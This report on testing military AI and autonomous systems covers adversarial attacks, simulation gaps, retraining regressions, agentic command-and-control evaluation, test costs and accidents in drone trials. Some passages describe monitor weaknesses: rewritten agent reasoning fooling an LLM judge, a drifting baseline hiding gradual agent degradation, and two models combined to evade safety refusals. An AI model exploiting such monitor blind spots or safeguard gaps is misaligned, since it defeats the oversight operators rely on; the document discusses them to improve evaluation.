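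The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the summary of the Air Force report, says that most research on such attacks assumes unimpeded access to the model. The committee thought an enemy was unlikely to get that access through the normal protections of a deployed system. The risk is greater for drones and boats than for a server in a guarded building, because an enemy can recover a crashed drone and study it. The committee also found that defenses, which developers design against known attacks, don't work against novel ones and often make the model less accurate on ordinary data.

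A good result therefore applies only to the attacks the test team tried. A red team, a group that plays the enemy, can try more attacks, and the committee recommended that the Air Force set one up for AI. But the real enemy has months to study the finished system.

### From simulation to the real world

Simulators leave things out, such as the sun glitter on the sea described earlier. Software trained in a simulator can also learn maneuvers that work only because the simulator is wrong, since training rewards whatever scores well there.

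People may also react to the real machine in ways that nobody simulated. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed an air combat program that easily beat a human pilot in a digital simulation. Engineers then put it in a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot aboard, who could switch it off and take over. Many of the novel maneuvers that had excited the team in simulation made the pilots shut the program off and end the test. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, described this result in April 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

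The case shows that the simulated wins were not evidence about flights with a person on board. It doesn't show how far performance fell, because Wallin gave no figures, or that the maneuvers would have failed, because the pilots stopped them. An uncrewed aircraft would have no pilot on board to stop its maneuvers, though its commanders might also hesitate to use a machine whose behavior alarms them.

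Testers check a simulation by comparing it with live runs, but the check is weak when there are few live runs. Suppose the simulation predicts that the boat will succeed in 90 percent of encounters, and it succeeds in 36 of 40 live runs, which is also 90 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is still 76 to 97 percent. The simulation's prediction could be off by more than ten points, and running more simulated encounters would not narrow the interval.

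### A changed system

Engineers who fix a fault in conventional software can often show that the fix affects only one part of the program. But retraining a neural network adjusts numbers that contribute to many of its answers, so the retrained network may recognize jet skis better and skiffs worse.

In Shaya's radar experiments, a network that had to identify vehicles from an angle 45 degrees away from any in its training images was right 22.4 percent of the time. When the training set included images from the test angle for most vehicle types, accuracy on the remaining types was 9.0 percent, and the network mistook most of their images for types it had seen from that angle. A military would naturally update a detector this way, since intelligence services will rarely obtain new images of every enemy vehicle at once. The detector's average score could then rise while it became worse at recognizing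 the vehicles for which there were no new images.

An average can hide such changes. Suppose the old and new versions of the boat's detector each find 800 of the same 1,000 armed boats. The new version may have found 50 that the old one missed and missed 50 that the old one found. If the 50 newly missed boats are all skiffs in rough water, the harbor has a new weak point. Testers can see this only by comparing the versions picture by picture.

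Freezing the software avoids the problem for a while, but the enemy and the surroundings continue to change. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned that AI without regular updates will "go stale" and could be worse than having no AI, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He expected updates within hours and days instead of months and years. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* argues that the Pentagon's processes for verifying software have not kept pace with how fast software can now change.

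### What the National Academies told the US Air Force

The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, asked the National Academies to study how it tested AI under operational conditions. The Academies are private institutions that advise the US government on science. In 2023, their committee reported that the department relied largely on "ad hoc and bespoke processes" and had no standard, repeatable way of testing or buying AI. The lack of formal practice made the committee's assessment harder. The committee also found that most of the projects it reviewed followed sound commercial methods.

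The committee's main advice was to keep testing systems after they enter service, as their data and software change, and to fit them with instruments that record how well they perform. One chapter, the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), notes that most AI models don't learn by themselves in the field but change when engineers retrain them. Each retraining calls for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to check that nothing has become worse.

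The committee also found that nobody below the secretary and the two service chiefs had enough authority to change testing across the department. It recommended a "champion", a general or senior civilian with money and power over AI testing. The Air Force chief of staff had already put one general in charge of experimentation while an earlier Academies study of that subject was still under way, and the general set up a permanent group to do the work. The Academies' news release, *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023), called for "immediate and sustained investments" in testing and several other areas.

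Some of this has happened. Manual 5000.101 and the two 2025 guidebooks now supply much of the formal Pentagon-wide guidance on testing AI that the committee had said was missing. The Air Force Test Pilot School started a course with Stanford University on testing AI. The Air Force also has an AI Center of Excellence, but FedTech (2025) describes its role as speeding new technology into operational use, which is different from testing it. It is unclear whether the department ever appointed a champion. In April 2025, Shanahan still judged that the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" to test AI, and Defense Secretary Hegseth has since listed test and evaluation among the barriers to remove, according to Air University.

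### Why command agents are harder to test

The Academies' report predates most work on software agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing test methods would work for agents that help commanders. This matters in practice because the Pentagon launched its Agent Network for commanders in June 2026 and Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI.

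The team reviewed 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test and found eight assumptions in four groups. They argue that the features that make agents useful weaken all eight.

In one of their scenarios, a planning agent supports a headquarters throughout a campaign. The commander gives it an objective, and it proposes courses of action. It remembers earlier sessions and revises its plans as the enemy moves, without waiting for instructions. It also delegates the planning of supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents and combines their answers. The table applies the eight assumptions to this agent.

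| Group | What established methods assume | What the planning agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behavior into classes and sample each one | Put together a new series of actions for every problem |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | Choose which reports to look up |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and databases stay the same | Use a logistics database that staff connected after the tests |
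| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Build each step on the last one and carry memories between runs |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Accumulate memories with no change of software version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Reorder its priorities as the campaign develops |
| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did alone | Combine three plans that conflict |
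| Supervisability | A person understands the system and can stop it in time | Produce plans faster than staff can check them |

Specifiability means that testers can describe the system well enough to choose test cases. Suppose two plans each reassign one unit. Moving a maintenance unit between support areas does little harm, but moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins could be disastrous. A tester who treats "reassign one unit" as a single class and tries one example could easily miss the difference.

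Stability is whether a result still holds on the next run or next month. Two headquarters can give the agent the same problem and receive different plans, because a small variation early on affects every later step. If the agent has a 98 percent chance of repeating each step the same way, it has only a 67 percent chance of repeating all 20 steps of a plan (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). Real steps don't all have the same chance, but longer tasks leave more room to diverge. Memory adds to the problem, because an agent that has planned for a month is in effect a different system from the one tested, even though its version number is the same. Changes in the agent's goals are also hard to judge from outside. The agent might shift fuel to the northern front because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the plan could look the same in either case.

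Composability is whether test results for the parts apply to the whole. The supply plan, the strike plan and the collection plan may each be sound, yet assume different timetables or put the same unit in different places. The fault exists only in the combined plan, so separate tests of the three agents can't find it. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two language models that each complied with fewer than 3 percent of an attacker's harmful requests. The attacker succeeded 43 percent of the time by using the two together. The experiment shows how misleading separate results can be, though it involved a deliberate attack and not a military planning system.

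Supervisability means whether operators can catch the agent's mistakes. A high approval rate is ambiguous evidence of this, because approvals rise when the agent is good or when operators stop reading carefully. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a proposal, and why.

In the terms of an assurance case, the evidence may be accurate and the claims reasonable, but the argument connecting them fails. A hundred good plans in the laboratory are evidence about the agent in the field only if that agent is similar enough to the one tested.

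The study acknowledges that it inferred the problems from how agents and test methods work, without running experiments, and that classified programs may have better methods than the public documents describe. A designer can strengthen several of the weakened assumptions by clearing the agent's memory after each session, fixing its list of tools and removing the three helpers. The agent would then be easier to test, but it would no longer remember the campaign or share out the work, which were reasons for buying it.

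### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence doesn't support a broad claim such as "the agent plans campaigns well". They describe four kinds of narrower claim that remain possible if the methods behind them mature.

One kind of claim covers only a limited mission, as an operational design domain does for the patrol boat. For example, the navy might claim only that its agent can plan patrols for three named harbors, using four approved databases. As with the boat, the weakness is that an enemy can push the situation outside the limits.

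Another kind covers how the agent reached its plan as well as the plan itself. Testers record which sources the agent consulted and which tools it used, then check the sequence for unsafe or invalid steps. Reading thousands of these records takes many people, so developers increasingly have another language model grade them. Richard and colleagues advise using these automated judges for exploration and sorting, not for certification. In one study they cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.

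Hard limits on particular actions are easier to support. A separate program, like the boat's runtime monitor, can block any order to move a unit unless an officer has authorized it, whatever the agent proposes. This works for rules that engineers can write precisely, such as "no movement without authorization", but not for "respect the commander's intent".

Testers can also measure how much the agent's plans vary from run to run. If they give it the same problem 100 times, starting each time with the same memory, and 97 plans stay within the fuel limit, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 92 percent of its plans would stay within it. That claim applies only to that problem, that version of the agent and that starting memory.

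### Stating the conditions

The first step in dealing with narrow results is to record what each result applies to. For the boat, this would include the place, season, sensor, types of target, enemy tactics and software version. Shaya recommends reporting a radar classifier's accuracy with its scores on the background alone and the vehicle alone, and the gap between the training and test angles. A buyer who saw that a network scored 76 percent with the vehicle removed would know not to trust its 97 percent score elsewhere.

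The list can include only conditions that somebody thought of. Before the radar studies, few testers would have listed the patch of ground the vehicle stood on. The label also doesn't stop anyone from using the boat outside the listed conditions, and a commander with no other boats may have good reason to.

### Retesting after changes

Regression tests catch many of the faults an update introduces, and most of these tests can run automatically overnight. But they cover only the old cases, and a new version can fail in situations the old one never met. Live trials are too slow to repeat for every update, so a navy that updates its boat's software weekly will rely mostly on simulation and recorded data to test the latest version.

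Shanahan suggested that in wartime some testing could move from central facilities to fighting units, with specially qualified people in each. These testers would know the local conditions and could test against the enemy their unit currently faces. But they would also be short of time and would work for the commander who wants the software update.

Richard and colleagues think militaries could borrow another approach from medical device regulation. Regulators approve a limited range of changes in advance, and the developer can then make them without applying again. The developer still has to test each change, so this shortens approval more than testing. Regulators must also know beforehand which changes are safe, and Shaya's 9 percent result suggests that this is hard to judge for learned software.

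None of this helps if nobody declares a change. The enemy will not announce new tactics, and an agent's memory grows without a software release. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and occasionally giving it a sample of the inputs the real one receives. If the two start to produce different plans, the memory has probably changed the agent's behavior. But the comparison doesn't show which plan is better, and if the enemy changes tactics, both versions may fail together.

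### Giving evidence an expiry date

If a test result has an expiry date, somebody has to review it even when no one has noticed a change. If, for example, there is a 5 percent chance each week of an undeclared change that invalidates the result, the chance that it still holds after 13 weeks is 0.95¹³, or about 51 percent. Nobody knows the true weekly figure for a war, and it would be much higher during an offensive than in a quiet month.

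For that reason, expiry conditions may work better than a fixed date. The boat's results could expire when it moves to another coast, when the enemy uses a new kind of craft, or when the boat's alarm rate changes by more than a set amount. Richard and colleagues recommend naming a person who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty, so that officials keep renewing the decision to field a system. They also say that no one has established how large a change in behavior should trigger new tests or a return to the old version.

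A system doesn't necessarily become dangerous when its test results expire. If a boat's results expire during a battle, its commander has to choose between using it anyway and going without it. The expiry date shows that using the boat is a risk, but doesn't reduce that risk.

### Monitoring in service

Of these answers, only monitoring uses data from the conditions the system is operating in. Software can compare incoming pictures with the training pictures, or watch for changes in how often the detector raises an alarm, and then warn the operator or trigger a retest.

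Detecting a shift takes time. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models (2026)*, which examines monitoring tools for drones on tasks such as search and rescue, points out that evaluations often consider whether a tool detects a shift but overlook how long it takes. Suppose the boat's detector normally raises an alarm on 5 percent of pictures and haze reduces this to 3 percent. A monitor that allows a 5 percent chance of a false warning at each check needs about 630 independent pictures for an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. If the camera gives one independent picture every ten seconds, collecting them takes an hour and three-quarters, and an attack could be over by then. If it ran these checks back to back, the monitor would also give a false warning about every 35 hours in good weather.

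The monitor also rarely has the correct answers to compare with the detector's output. An operator can spot false alarms by looking at the screen, but a boat that the detector misses may leave no record. And if the enemy has started arming ordinary fishing boats, the pictures look the same as before, so a monitor that compares pictures can't detect the change.

Agents need monitors that track their actions, such as which tools they use and in what order, as well as their inputs. Richard and colleagues found that methods for monitoring actions are much less developed than those for monitoring input data. Some monitors update their baseline for normal behavior as they run, which reduces false alarms. But if an agent gets worse slowly enough, the baseline can shift with it, so that the monitor never raises an alarm.

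## What does testing cost, and when does it pay for itself?

Retesting after every update and in every new place costs money, and it is hard to find out how much. A review by IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, found "minimal" progress since 1994 in making test costs visible. It also found inconsistencies between services, between programs in the same service, and within single programs.

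### What the money buys

For a day of live trials with the patrol boat, the navy needs a closed stretch of water, target boats with crews, instruments to record what happens, and engineers to run the trial. It may also damage or lose a boat. By then it has paid for labeled pictures, computing time, a simulator, and checks that the simulator matches conditions at sea.

Most public cost figures are budgets for resources that many programs share. HigherGov, a company that tracks government spending, gives the 2026 request for running the Air Force's test center in *Test and Evaluation Support* and has a page of the same name for the Navy's ranges. Its *Central Test and Evaluation Investment Development (CTEIP)* covers test equipment for use by several services. The U.S. Congress provided extra money, some of it for AI, in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025). Nextgov's *JAIC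 Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported on a shared contract for AI testing. The Department of Defense's budget document *Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2024) gives the cost of oversight.

| Part of the cost | Public figure | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges, including staff | $1.1 billion requested for the Air Force and $464 million for the Navy, 2026 (HigherGov) | Weapons in general |
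| Shared instruments and equipment | $543 million requested, 2026 (HigherGov) | Weapons in general |
| Shared digital test environment | $250 million, available until 2029 (U.S. Congress) | Weapons in general |
| AI capabilities for the center that manages test infrastructure | $124 million, available until 2029 (U.S. Congress) | AI |
| Test data, test software and outside testers | Contract ceiling of more than $249 million (Nextgov) | AI |
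| Independent oversight | $136 million requested for one budget line, 2025 (Department of Defense) | Weapons in general |
| Lost or worn vehicles, targets, role-players, simulator checks, computing | Not itemized | |

Adding these amounts together doesn't give the price of testing any one system. The amounts are also small compared with what the Pentagon spends on the systems themselves. The 2025 law provided $1.4 billion to expand the small-drone industry, about 11 times what it provided for AI capabilities at the test center.

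The $249 million is a limit on orders, and actual spending may be far lower. In 2022 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center announced agreements with 79 vendors, worth up to $15 million each. According to CDAO, the office that took over the center's work, programs can order anything from a test dataset to a full operational test. But HigherGov's record of the agreement with Scale AI lists 0 percent of the ceiling as used. Such records may be incomplete, but they give no sign that programs have ordered much under the contract.

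### What share of a program's cost goes to testing?

The best-known measurement of testing costs is in *The Marginal Cost to Programs of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2011), a briefing by the operational testing office, DOT&E. The service test agencies and IDA reviewed 76 weapon programs and found that operational testing cost an average of 0.654 percent of what the program spent on developing and buying the system, or about $6.5 million for every $1 billion. Only seven programs spent more than 1.51 percent.

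Testing took a high share of a program's cost mainly when the program was cheap, because a test needs a range, instruments and a crew however much the system costs. The share also depended on range fees, the price of anything the test used up, and whether the system was new or modified, since new systems generally cost more to test.

The office had an interest in showing that its tests were cheap, but the service agencies that helped with the review had less reason to understate the cost. A more serious limitation is that the figure leaves out developmental testing. It also counts only the extra cost to the program, so it probably excludes much of the upkeep of the test ranges. The figure dates from 2011, before the armed forces bought much software built with machine learning.

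Counting all testing gives larger numbers. *How much testing is enough?* (Mortlock, 2018) compared the plans for two Army weapons. Testing would have cost $293 million for a new missile, or 4 percent of the program's lifetime cost, and $417 million for a new combat vehicle, or 0.5 percent. Mortlock, a retired Army project manager, explains that a missile test usually destroys the missile and that testers need many firings for statistical confidence. The vehicle's lifetime cost also included $37 billion for operation and support, while a missile mostly sits in storage.

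How expensive testing looks depends on what it is compared with. The missile's $293 million test cost was 4 percent of its lifetime cost but equal to 30 percent of its development budget. The second figure matters more to a program manager who has to find the money during development. Testing can also take a larger share of spending late in development. On the EA-18G, a radar-jamming aircraft, testing was a small share of development spending overall, but DOT&E noted that in later years it could exceed all other development costs.

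Testing budgets set at past shares of program cost would pay for little statistical evidence about autonomous systems. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and related technology in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. If operational testing took 0.654 percent of that, it would get about $88 million for all the drones, boats and ground vehicles in the request combined. At the price assumed in the next example, that wouldn't be enough to show that even one system fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

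### An illustration: a cheap drone and an expensive aircraft

If each live trial cost $50,000, the 299 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 would cost about $15 million, and the 2,995 needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 would cost about $150 million. The $50,000 price and the prices below are assumptions, not figures from any program.

| | Cheap drone | Expensive aircraft |
|---|---|---|
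| Price of one | $2,000 | $100 million |
| First order | 1,000 drones, $2 million | 100 aircraft, $10 billion |
| 299 trials ($15 million) | 7.5 times the order | 0.15 percent of the order |
| 2,995 trials ($150 million) | 75 times the order | 1.5 percent of the order |

Spending $15 million to test $2 million worth of drones would make little sense. Testing small drones should cost less than that, because they don't need a large range or an expensive crew. But even at $5,000 a trial, 299 trials would cost $1.5 million, three-quarters of the price of the order.

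Larger orders lower the cost of testing per drone. If the military buys 100,000 drones of the same design, $15 million of testing adds $150 to the price of each. That is still 7.5 percent of the price, but it may be worth paying. The calculation depends on all 100,000 drones using the same software, and drone makers in a war may change it every few weeks.

For the aircraft, the risk of losing one during testing can matter more than the price of each trial, because one crash would cost the same as 2,000 trials. The next section describes one such loss, of an uncrewed fighter prototype called the YFQ-42A. Flights may also cost far more than $50,000 each. At $500,000 each, the 2,995 trials would cost $1.5 billion, or 15 percent of the cost of the order, and the program would have to rely mainly on simulation.

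### When does a test pay for itself?

In money alone, testing pays for itself when

chance of finding a costly fault × (cost of fixing it later − cost of fixing it now) > cost of the tests.

Suppose the navy plans to buy 100 patrol boats, and there is a 50 percent chance that the design has a serious fault. Engineers could fix it now for $1 million, but after delivery the repair would cost $300,000 a boat, or $30 million. If the fault exists, finding it before delivery saves $29 million. The number of trials worth running depends on how often the fault appears.

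| Trials | Cost of trials | Expected saving if the fault appears in 1 encounter in 10 | Expected saving if it appears in 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $2 million | $14.3 million | $4.8 million |
| 299 | $15 million | $14.5 million | $13.8 million |

The first 40 trials save more than they cost, whether the fault is common or rare. The other 259 cost about $13 million and save only another $0.2 million in repairs if the fault is common, or $9 million if it is rare, so repair savings alone don't cover their cost. If the navy were buying 200 boats, a late repair would cost twice as much, and the extra trials would save about $18 million on the rare fault, which is more than they cost.

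This calculation leaves out the reasons most people have for testing weapons. It puts no value on the ferry passengers the boat might hit or the harbor it might fail to protect, and either could justify far more than 299 trials. It also doesn't count the harm of leaving the harbor without the boats during the longer test's 75 days at sea.

### Why AI adds to the bill

Testing a conventional weapon costs the most before the forces receive it. Retired general Jack Shanahan recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Air Force used to upgrade its older command software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. If the navy upgraded its boats' software every two years and repeated its 40 live runs each time, it would spend $2 million every two years. With monthly updates, it would spend $24 million a year, or $240 million over ten years, which is more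 than the $200 million the boats cost to buy.

Testing most updates in simulation avoids much of that expense, but simulation has running costs too. Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared infrastructure for AI, told GAO that buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to support it over time (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). Buyers are used to hardware and find it hard to predict what cloud services and computing power will cost.

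Each new theater also calls for new data. If three people each spend a minute labeling every one of 10,000 pictures, the work takes 500 hours. Collecting the pictures can cost much more, because somebody has to take cameras and target boats to the right coast in the right season, possibly within range of an enemy. Officials at FEMA, the American disaster agency, had the same problem with new regions. GAO reports that they expected a model that finds damaged buildings in aerial images to become less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images.

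Skilled people are scarce as well. Officials at all five agencies in that GAO review, including the Department of Defense, said they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Test organizations compete for these people with technology companies that pay much more.

#### When the vendor holds the data

A navy that buys a detector doesn't automatically get the pictures that trained it, the records of the company's own tests or a digital model of the boat. Testers need the training pictures to check whether their test pictures are new to the detector, and they may have to pay to repeat the company's trials if they don't have its test records.

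Waiting for models and data can also add to the cost of testing. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), Air Force testers said they depend on purchasing officials to obtain both through the contract. In some cases, getting them from the contractor took an extra year of negotiations. Army testers similarly had to go through the program manager. The simplest remedy is to ask for the data before signing the contract, when the company still wants the sale, but that works only if testers are involved early enough to say what they need.

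Contracts can also leave out the testing itself. FEMA bought a generative AI planning tool through an existing contract to save time, and then found that it couldn't require the vendor to run tests after the award. Officials working on Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find possible targets in images, learned that their early contracts lacked requirements clear enough to hold vendors accountable. They have since added performance requirements and more specific terms on data rights.

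A vendor who controls the software can also charge for it every year. The Army rejected a proposal to license AI targeting software for its XM30 combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. That price was for using the software, not testing it, but money spent on licenses can't be spent on tests. A buyer who depends on one vendor also has little power to demand data.

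### Does early testing save money?

Many engineers and auditors argue that testing early and in small rounds makes a program cheaper because it catches faults before they spread. The Maven officials did something like this by giving several vendors small contracts and testing their products before committing to larger purchases.

GAO made the fullest case in its December 2025 report, which compared Pentagon test policies with the practices of leading companies it had studied earlier. These companies build a product in repeated cycles of design, testing and production. They start with a minimum viable product, which has just enough functions to be useful, and improve it later. Engineers test a digital twin, a virtual copy of the product, alongside physical prototypes. Everyone works from a digital thread, a shared record of design and test data. Users give feedback throughout.

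The Pentagon followed some of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but its test policies largely lacked them for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. GAO examined eight programs and found no evidence that they had used the practices in testing. Officials in nearly half of the programs said they hadn't asked testers for advice when they planned how to buy the weapon.

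GAO made 13 recommendations. In twelve of them, it asked the Defense Department, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy each to make the same three policy changes: consult testers when planning a purchase, test in repeated rounds with digital twins and digital threads, and write agreements that give users a continuing say. In the last, it asked the Pentagon's purchasing office to require programs to use the testers' advice.

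The department agreed with seven recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the one on user agreements, because it already had a policy directing programs to work with fleet operators when choosing what to test. GAO replied that this was no substitute for continuous feedback. As of March 2026, all 13 recommendations were still open, according to GAO, and most target dates fell between the end of 2026 and January 2028.

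The Pentagon also asked GAO to estimate what the changes would cost and save. GAO didn't, but it agreed that the department should weigh the costs, and pointed out that leading companies use these practices to deliver products on time at prices customers can afford. The savings are therefore inferred from how successful companies work. That is reasonable evidence, but a study of leading companies would leave out any that tested the same way and failed. A navy may also wait years for an attack on its harbor to show how well a system works, whereas a phone maker can learn from millions of customers within weeks.

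#### What late failures cost

The evidence that late failures are expensive is much stronger. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes an Army program that made nearly 10,000 of the first two versions of an augmented-reality headset for close combat, which didn't meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage. The Space Force canceled a new control system for GPS satellites in April 2026, after more than 13 years and over $7 billion.

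Early testing might not have saved all that money. The case is fairly strong for the headsets, since soldiers could have tried a few dozen before the Army bought thousands. It is harder to make for the satellite system. A test can reveal that a program is failing, but officials still have to stop it, and GAO blames this kind of waste mainly on programs that start with optimistic plans and immature technology, and on a budget process that rewards spending money quickly.

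Older studies have similar limits. Lo, Balaban and colleagues at IDA examined the cost of systems that proved operationally unsuitable, which usually means too unreliable or too hard to maintain. Evaluators judged 36 of the 136 systems that went through operational testing between 1984 and 2006 unsuitable, or 26 percent. The team asked how much of the resulting cost could have been avoided by better work during development, but it relied on a small, selected set of programs. When the Navy set out in 2004 to cut test costs by 20 percent, the research organization CNA predicted that early testing "could save money by discovering problems early", but it did not measure the savings.

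There is also little evidence that testing itself causes most delays. The Pentagon and the Navy complained that GAO's 2025 report unfairly blamed testing for late programs, and GAO clarified that the delays came from a combination of causes, including technical problems discovered late. An earlier GAO review found that fewer than 10 percent of the programs overseen by the operational testing office had serious disputes with it. Of the ten disputes GAO studied closely, only a few considerably affected cost or schedule.

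### Have shared tools and simulators cut costs?

Sharing simulators between programs should save money, because a single program can rarely afford a good one and several may need the same simulated coastline. The Army already models its vehicle test ranges digitally, and officials told GAO that they can run far more tests in simulation than on a physical range, including in weather that doesn't occur during the live trial.

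The clearest claim of savings concerns shared expertise. In its 2018 budget request, the Department of Defense credited a center for statistical test design with improving 83 test plans and avoiding about $150 million in test costs over four years. That is about $1.8 million per plan, which is plausible if better design removed a few dozen expensive trials from each. But the figure depends on an estimate of what the programs would otherwise have spent, and it comes from the center's own department.

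Spending on shared equipment has risen. The Department of Defense's *Central Test and Evaluation Investment Program (CTEIP)* (2017) requested $211 million for 2018, and the program's 2026 request was 2.6 times as large, before adjusting for inflation. The increase may save individual programs money, but the public budget figures don't show whether it does. IDA found "substantial" progress in combining simulation with live testing, but test costs became hardly any more visible over the same period. Without good records of past test costs, nobody can tell how much the simulators have saved.

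Access to the tools is uneven. Testers usually depend on programs for funding, and Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that programs with less money struggle to invest in digital tools. The Test Resource Management Center, which oversees test infrastructure for the whole department, can pay for projects too large for one service, but only if they meet the needs of several services. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that few programs had digital twins or threads that met leading practices.

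Two bills before the U.S. Congress in 2026 would address the sharing of test resources. A House bill includes a test repository and regional test hubs. A Senate bill would withhold some funds for containerized test instruments until the center reports on a common design for instruments used with uncrewed boats. If every boat program buys instruments that work only with its own boats, the navy pays for the same equipment several times.

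Even a good simulator saves money only if officials accept its results. Suppose one costs the navy $10 million and could replace 259 of the 299 live runs for each major version of the patrol boat. It would pay for itself with the first version, by saving about $13 million. But if officials still insist on all 299 live runs, the navy pays for both. The Army's search for a new camouflage pattern, which Mortlock managed, had a similar problem. The team relied mainly on controlled tests in which soldiers looked for camouflaged uniforms in photographs on a screen. Senior leaders trusted field trials more and demanded more of them each time the program came up for a decision. The testing took six years and cost $10 million.

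## What has gone wrong during tests?

Since 2025, reporters and manufacturers have described accidents in trials of uncrewed boats and aircraft, some of which wrecked a machine or left a person in the water. Most of the trials were American, which probably reflects which accidents become public more than where they happen. For several of the accidents, the only account of the cause comes from the manufacturer or an anonymous source.

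### The capsized towboat

On June 23, 2025, support boats were towing uncrewed boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a US Navy trial. One of the uncrewed boats suddenly accelerated past its support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention, and the Navy stopped the trial early, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

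The fullest account of the trial comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The trial was part of Replicator, a Pentagon program to field thousands of drones, and took place less than two months before the program's deadline. The boat was a GARC, a 16-foot craft built by BlackSea Technologies, with autonomy software from the defense contractor L3Harris. Its engine was in neutral, and the software was supposed to stay off until the boat was well out to sea.

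Once switched on, the software had to keep the drone boat at least 80 meters from every other object. If the towline was shorter than that, no maneuver could satisfy the rule, which may be why the boat sped up, slowed down and swept from side to side in front of the towboat. The towboat's captain could not take control of it. After the towboat capsized, the drone boat turned back toward it at speed, and it remains unclear why. The captain of another towboat steered into the drone boat's path, and a third boat pulled the first captain out of the water. All this took about three minutes.

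Safety investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released the lock on the boat's autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator didn't work for the company. The Navy had earlier blamed an "inadvertent command", which fits this finding. But a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software had also failed, citing breakdowns in communication between the boat's onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Both explanations may be right, since a better design wouldn't let one stray message activate a boat under tow.

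The Navy held a safety stand-down, a pause in which everyone involved reviews procedures. Engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands and displayed the current mode more prominently. Rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. More sea trials of the steering software might never have exposed this fault, because it lay in how someone ashore could switch the software on.

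### The drone boat collision

A few weeks later, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled one on the starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it on August 20. Saronic and BlackSea built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat from the footage as a Saronic Corsair and the moving one as a GARC.

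Neither boat carried a crew, and the reports mention no injuries. A technician who had climbed aboard the stalled boat to repair it would have been in serious danger.

Reuters' source attributed both this accident and the capsizing to a combination of software failures and human error. That doesn't explain why the moving boat hit a stationary one, since avoiding stationary objects is one of the basic jobs of a self-steering boat. A GARC can also run by remote control, and the public accounts don't include which mode it was in. If a person was steering, the collision is little evidence of how well the autonomy software works. If the software was steering, it may have failed to detect the other boat, or detected it and reacted too late. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

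No technical fix has become public either. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, according to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters doesn't report that L3Harris software was controlling either boat.

### The loss of a YFQ-42A

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters. On April 6, 2026, one crashed shortly after takeoff from a company-owned airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. A company spokesman said in General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended".

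The company paused flights but continued ground tests, and reviewed the accident jointly with the Air Force. The reviewers traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. Engineers changed the software, and technical authorities endorsed the changes. On May 21, about six weeks after the crash, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) announced that the jet was flying again.

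An autopilot needs the correct weight and center of gravity to predict how the aircraft will respond. At a given angle to the air, a wing's lift grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft 10 percent heavier than its autopilot is set for needs about 5 percent more speed to stay up (√1.10 = 1.05). If the center of gravity is further back than the autopilot is set for, the same movement of the controls will pitch the nose more sharply than intended. Either error is especially dangerous just after takeoff, when the aircraft has little height in which to recover. General Atomics hasn't published the size or direction of the error, so outsiders can't reconstruct what happened in the air.

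#### Was it an AI failure?

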